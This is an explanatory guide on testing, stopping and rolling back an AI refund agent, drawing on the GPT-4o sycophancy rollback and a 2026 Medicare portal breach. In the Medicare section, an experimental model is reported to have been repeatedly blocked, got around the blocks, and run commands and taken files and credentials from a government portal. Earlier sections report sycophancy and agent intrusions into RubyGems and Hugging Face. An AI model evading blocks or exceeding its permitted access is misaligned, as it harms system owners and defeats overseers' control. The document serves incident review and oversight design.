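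The retailer should also rehearse a rollback, which means withdrawing the agent or returning to an earlier version. A rehearsal might reveal that the supplier has already deleted the previous version, or that refunds waiting overnight still go out after somebody switches the agent off. The contract should require the supplier to keep the last approved version, and the stop switch should also freeze waiting refunds.

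Outsiders need a way to report problems. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of its agents' incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. The retailer should have an address where customers, and strangers who receive someone else's refund, can report problems, and somebody should check it every day.

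The retailer also needs thresholds at which the agent stops without waiting for a meeting. Someone at a meeting will suggest that two errors are a coincidence, which may be true, so the retailer should calculate in advance how often two errors would occur by chance.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a withdrawal involving GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The fault was in how the model talked to people rather than in an agent's actions, but the company had to make the same decisions about testing and release as it would for an agent.

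The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the training signal that had controlled sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared prompts instead of live users, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy either, so no test could have stopped the launch because of it. Yet a whole section of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, was about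 avoiding sycophancy, Steven Adler told Fortune (2025).

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. Users tend to rate a sycophantic model highly, so the user trial was a poor check for sycophancy.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

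OpenAI withdrew the update fairly quickly, within five days of starting to release it, but the update had reached everyone in two days. If OpenAI had given it to only 1% of users that weekend, the fault would have reached about 5 million people at most, though the company might have taken longer to notice it with fewer complaints. The rollback couldn't help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions.

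OpenAI then changed its release process. It had used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) mostly to track progress. It now promised to block launches over such behaviour, and over problems with reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer volunteers an early trial, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

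OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' doubts, but they may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If so, a rule that any doubt blocks a launch would block many good ones. A reasonable compromise is to require one more test when a tester has doubts. Here, a few days spent checking whether the model agreed with bad ideas would probably have exposed the fault.

### Full and shortened re-tests

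The GPT-4o update shows why each update should have to pass its own test before release. The previous version's good record and separate tests of the update's parts were little help in predicting how the new version would behave. But if the retailer's supplier sends an update every month, checking 3,000 new cases by hand each time would take 600 hours, or a week's work for 15 people, so the retailer needs a shorter test for some updates.

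The retailer can run the approved version and the new one on the same 3,000 recorded cases, then have people check only those where the payee, the amount or the content of the reply differs. If 60 cases differ, checking them takes 12 hours. The retailer should also run the approved version twice to see how much its answers vary between runs. If those two runs differ in 50 cases and the two versions differ in 60, the update probably changed little.

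Like any replay of recorded cases, this method can miss changes that appear only in a longer exchange. It can also miss a gradual decline in the agent. If each monthly update raised the rate of serious errors by 5%, too little to notice, the rate would be 80% higher after a year. The retailer should therefore compare every update with the last version that passed a full test instead of last month's version.

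How much to re-test should depend on what the change could affect, whatever the supplier calls it.

| Change | Re-test |
| --- | --- |
| Layout or greeting of replies | Shortened |
| Wording of one refund rule | Shortened, plus new cases under that rule |
| A new permission | The gate for that permission, with tests of how it combines with the others |
| A new underlying model, or a change the supplier can't explain | Full, then a return to 1,000 cases a week |

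If several changes arrive together, the retailer should test the combined version. It should also decide in advance how many differences would require extending a shortened test to a full one.

An urgent repair is also an update. OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the system prompt was sensible because restoring the old version took another day, but a company in a hurry could easily introduce a second fault that way. The retailer can avoid this risk by returning the agent to drafting until the repair passes its re-test.

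### The Medicare portal, June to October 2026

OpenAI took far longer to discover what one of its unreleased models had done to a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model accessed the site during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was experimental, was not meant for the public, and lacked the full safeguards of released products.

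OpenAI had asked the model to use published statistics to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model was repeatedly blocked and found a way around the blocks. It got into a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

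The breach happened on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the government documents that provide most of the later dates.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
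| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face led it to search older runs. It had taken about a week to trace that attack to its own agents. OpenAI had kept enough records to reconstruct the breach, but nobody noticed it in them for almost eight weeks. Searching afterwards is also expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to review about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

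The four weeks between discovery and notice are harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the October inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. But the extra time didn't produce an accurate account. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, whereas OpenAI's later statement said the model had retrieved some. An agency can't replace a stolen password until it knows about the theft.

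OpenAI sent the email to an address for public tips, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. He said OpenAI had learnt that it is better to give notice even with partial information. OpenAI had also promised to notify affected parties immediately and to monitor new models more closely during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

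That promise goes further than the procedure OpenAI had announced on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which lets any employee report a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify an outside organisation, have no fixed timetable. The Medicare breach would probably have been a complex case.

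In November, Albanese said Australia would make AI companies report such incidents and would create a regulator that could penalise them, with legislation planned for 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A legal duty won't guarantee fast reporting. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the government's own Services Australia took 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator. The retailer should therefore set its own deadline of one working day for telling affected customers what it knows, and keep a list of contacts at the supplier and the bank.

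### What nobody can take back

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. As Marketing AI Institute pointed out, the company couldn't have done so if it had published the weights.

If the agent discloses data, the owner can cancel a password or an access key but not a home address. The retailer therefore has to test whether the agent discloses addresses before letting it write to anyone.

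Once the overnight wait is over, the retailer has to ask the recipient or the bank to return a misdirected refund. It can also pay the right customer, who then loses nothing, but the retailer will have paid twice. Catching more errors in the overnight check therefore reduces the harm from faults that testing missed.

Staff may also come to depend on the agent. If the 40 people who had moved to other work needed a week to return, a backlog of 8,000 cases would build up. Working normal hours, all 50 staff can handle only as many cases as arrive, so the backlog would not shrink. If everyone worked 10% longer, clearing it would take eight weeks. Some staff might also have forgotten the refund rules, or have joined after the agent took over.

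The retailer could keep a working alternative to the agent by having staff take turns handling 500 cases a week by hand. This takes up the time of two or three people and gives the retailer a current human error rate to compare with the agent's.

How much an organisation must finish before release therefore depends on what it could undo afterwards. The retailer can test the tone of the agent's letters after release, because it can apologise for a rude one. Before release, it must measure how often the agent pays the wrong person and train the operators who check the waiting refunds. It should also arrange for staff to keep handling some cases by hand before it moves anyone to another job.

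### A stop rule for the refund agent

At full use, operators open 2,000 of the waiting refunds each week, or about 286 a day. If the agent makes one serious error in 2,000 cases and operators catch 80% of the errors in the cases they open, they will find one about every nine days. They will find two on the same day by chance about twice a year. If a fault raises the rate to one in 100, they have a 67% chance of finding at least two on the first day and an 89% chance of doing so on at least one of the first two days.

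Two errors in a day are therefore a sensible trigger. Only errors that operators find in these checks should count towards it. If customers reported every error that got through and the retailer counted those too, it would stop a good agent about once a week. Complaints should instead count towards the existing limit of ten errors a week.

| | Rule at full use |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | Operators find two serious errors in one day's checks, or the record of the agent's actions stops working |
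| Person | The supervisor on duty, who needs nobody's permission |
| Time allowed | 15 minutes to switch off the permission to pay and freeze the waiting refunds; after that, software does both |
| In the meantime | The agent only drafts, and staff send each refund |
| Restart | The head of fraud prevention signs after staff have repaired the record, if it failed, and checked the rest of the frozen refunds, finding at most one more serious error; otherwise the agent must pass the paying gate again and start at 1,000 cases a week |

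After a stop, about 1,140 of that day's refunds would still need checking, which would take ten people nearly three days. An agent that makes one serious error in 2,000 cases would pass this check about 92% of the time, while one that makes one in 100 would almost never pass. An agent that makes one in 500 would pass nearly half the time, but it would average 20 errors a week and soon exceed the weekly limit. The existing rule for errors that share a cause still applies after a restart.

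Before the agent pays its first real refund, the retailer should plant two errors on the same day and see whether the payments stop within 15 minutes. The supervisor shouldn't know the day in advance.
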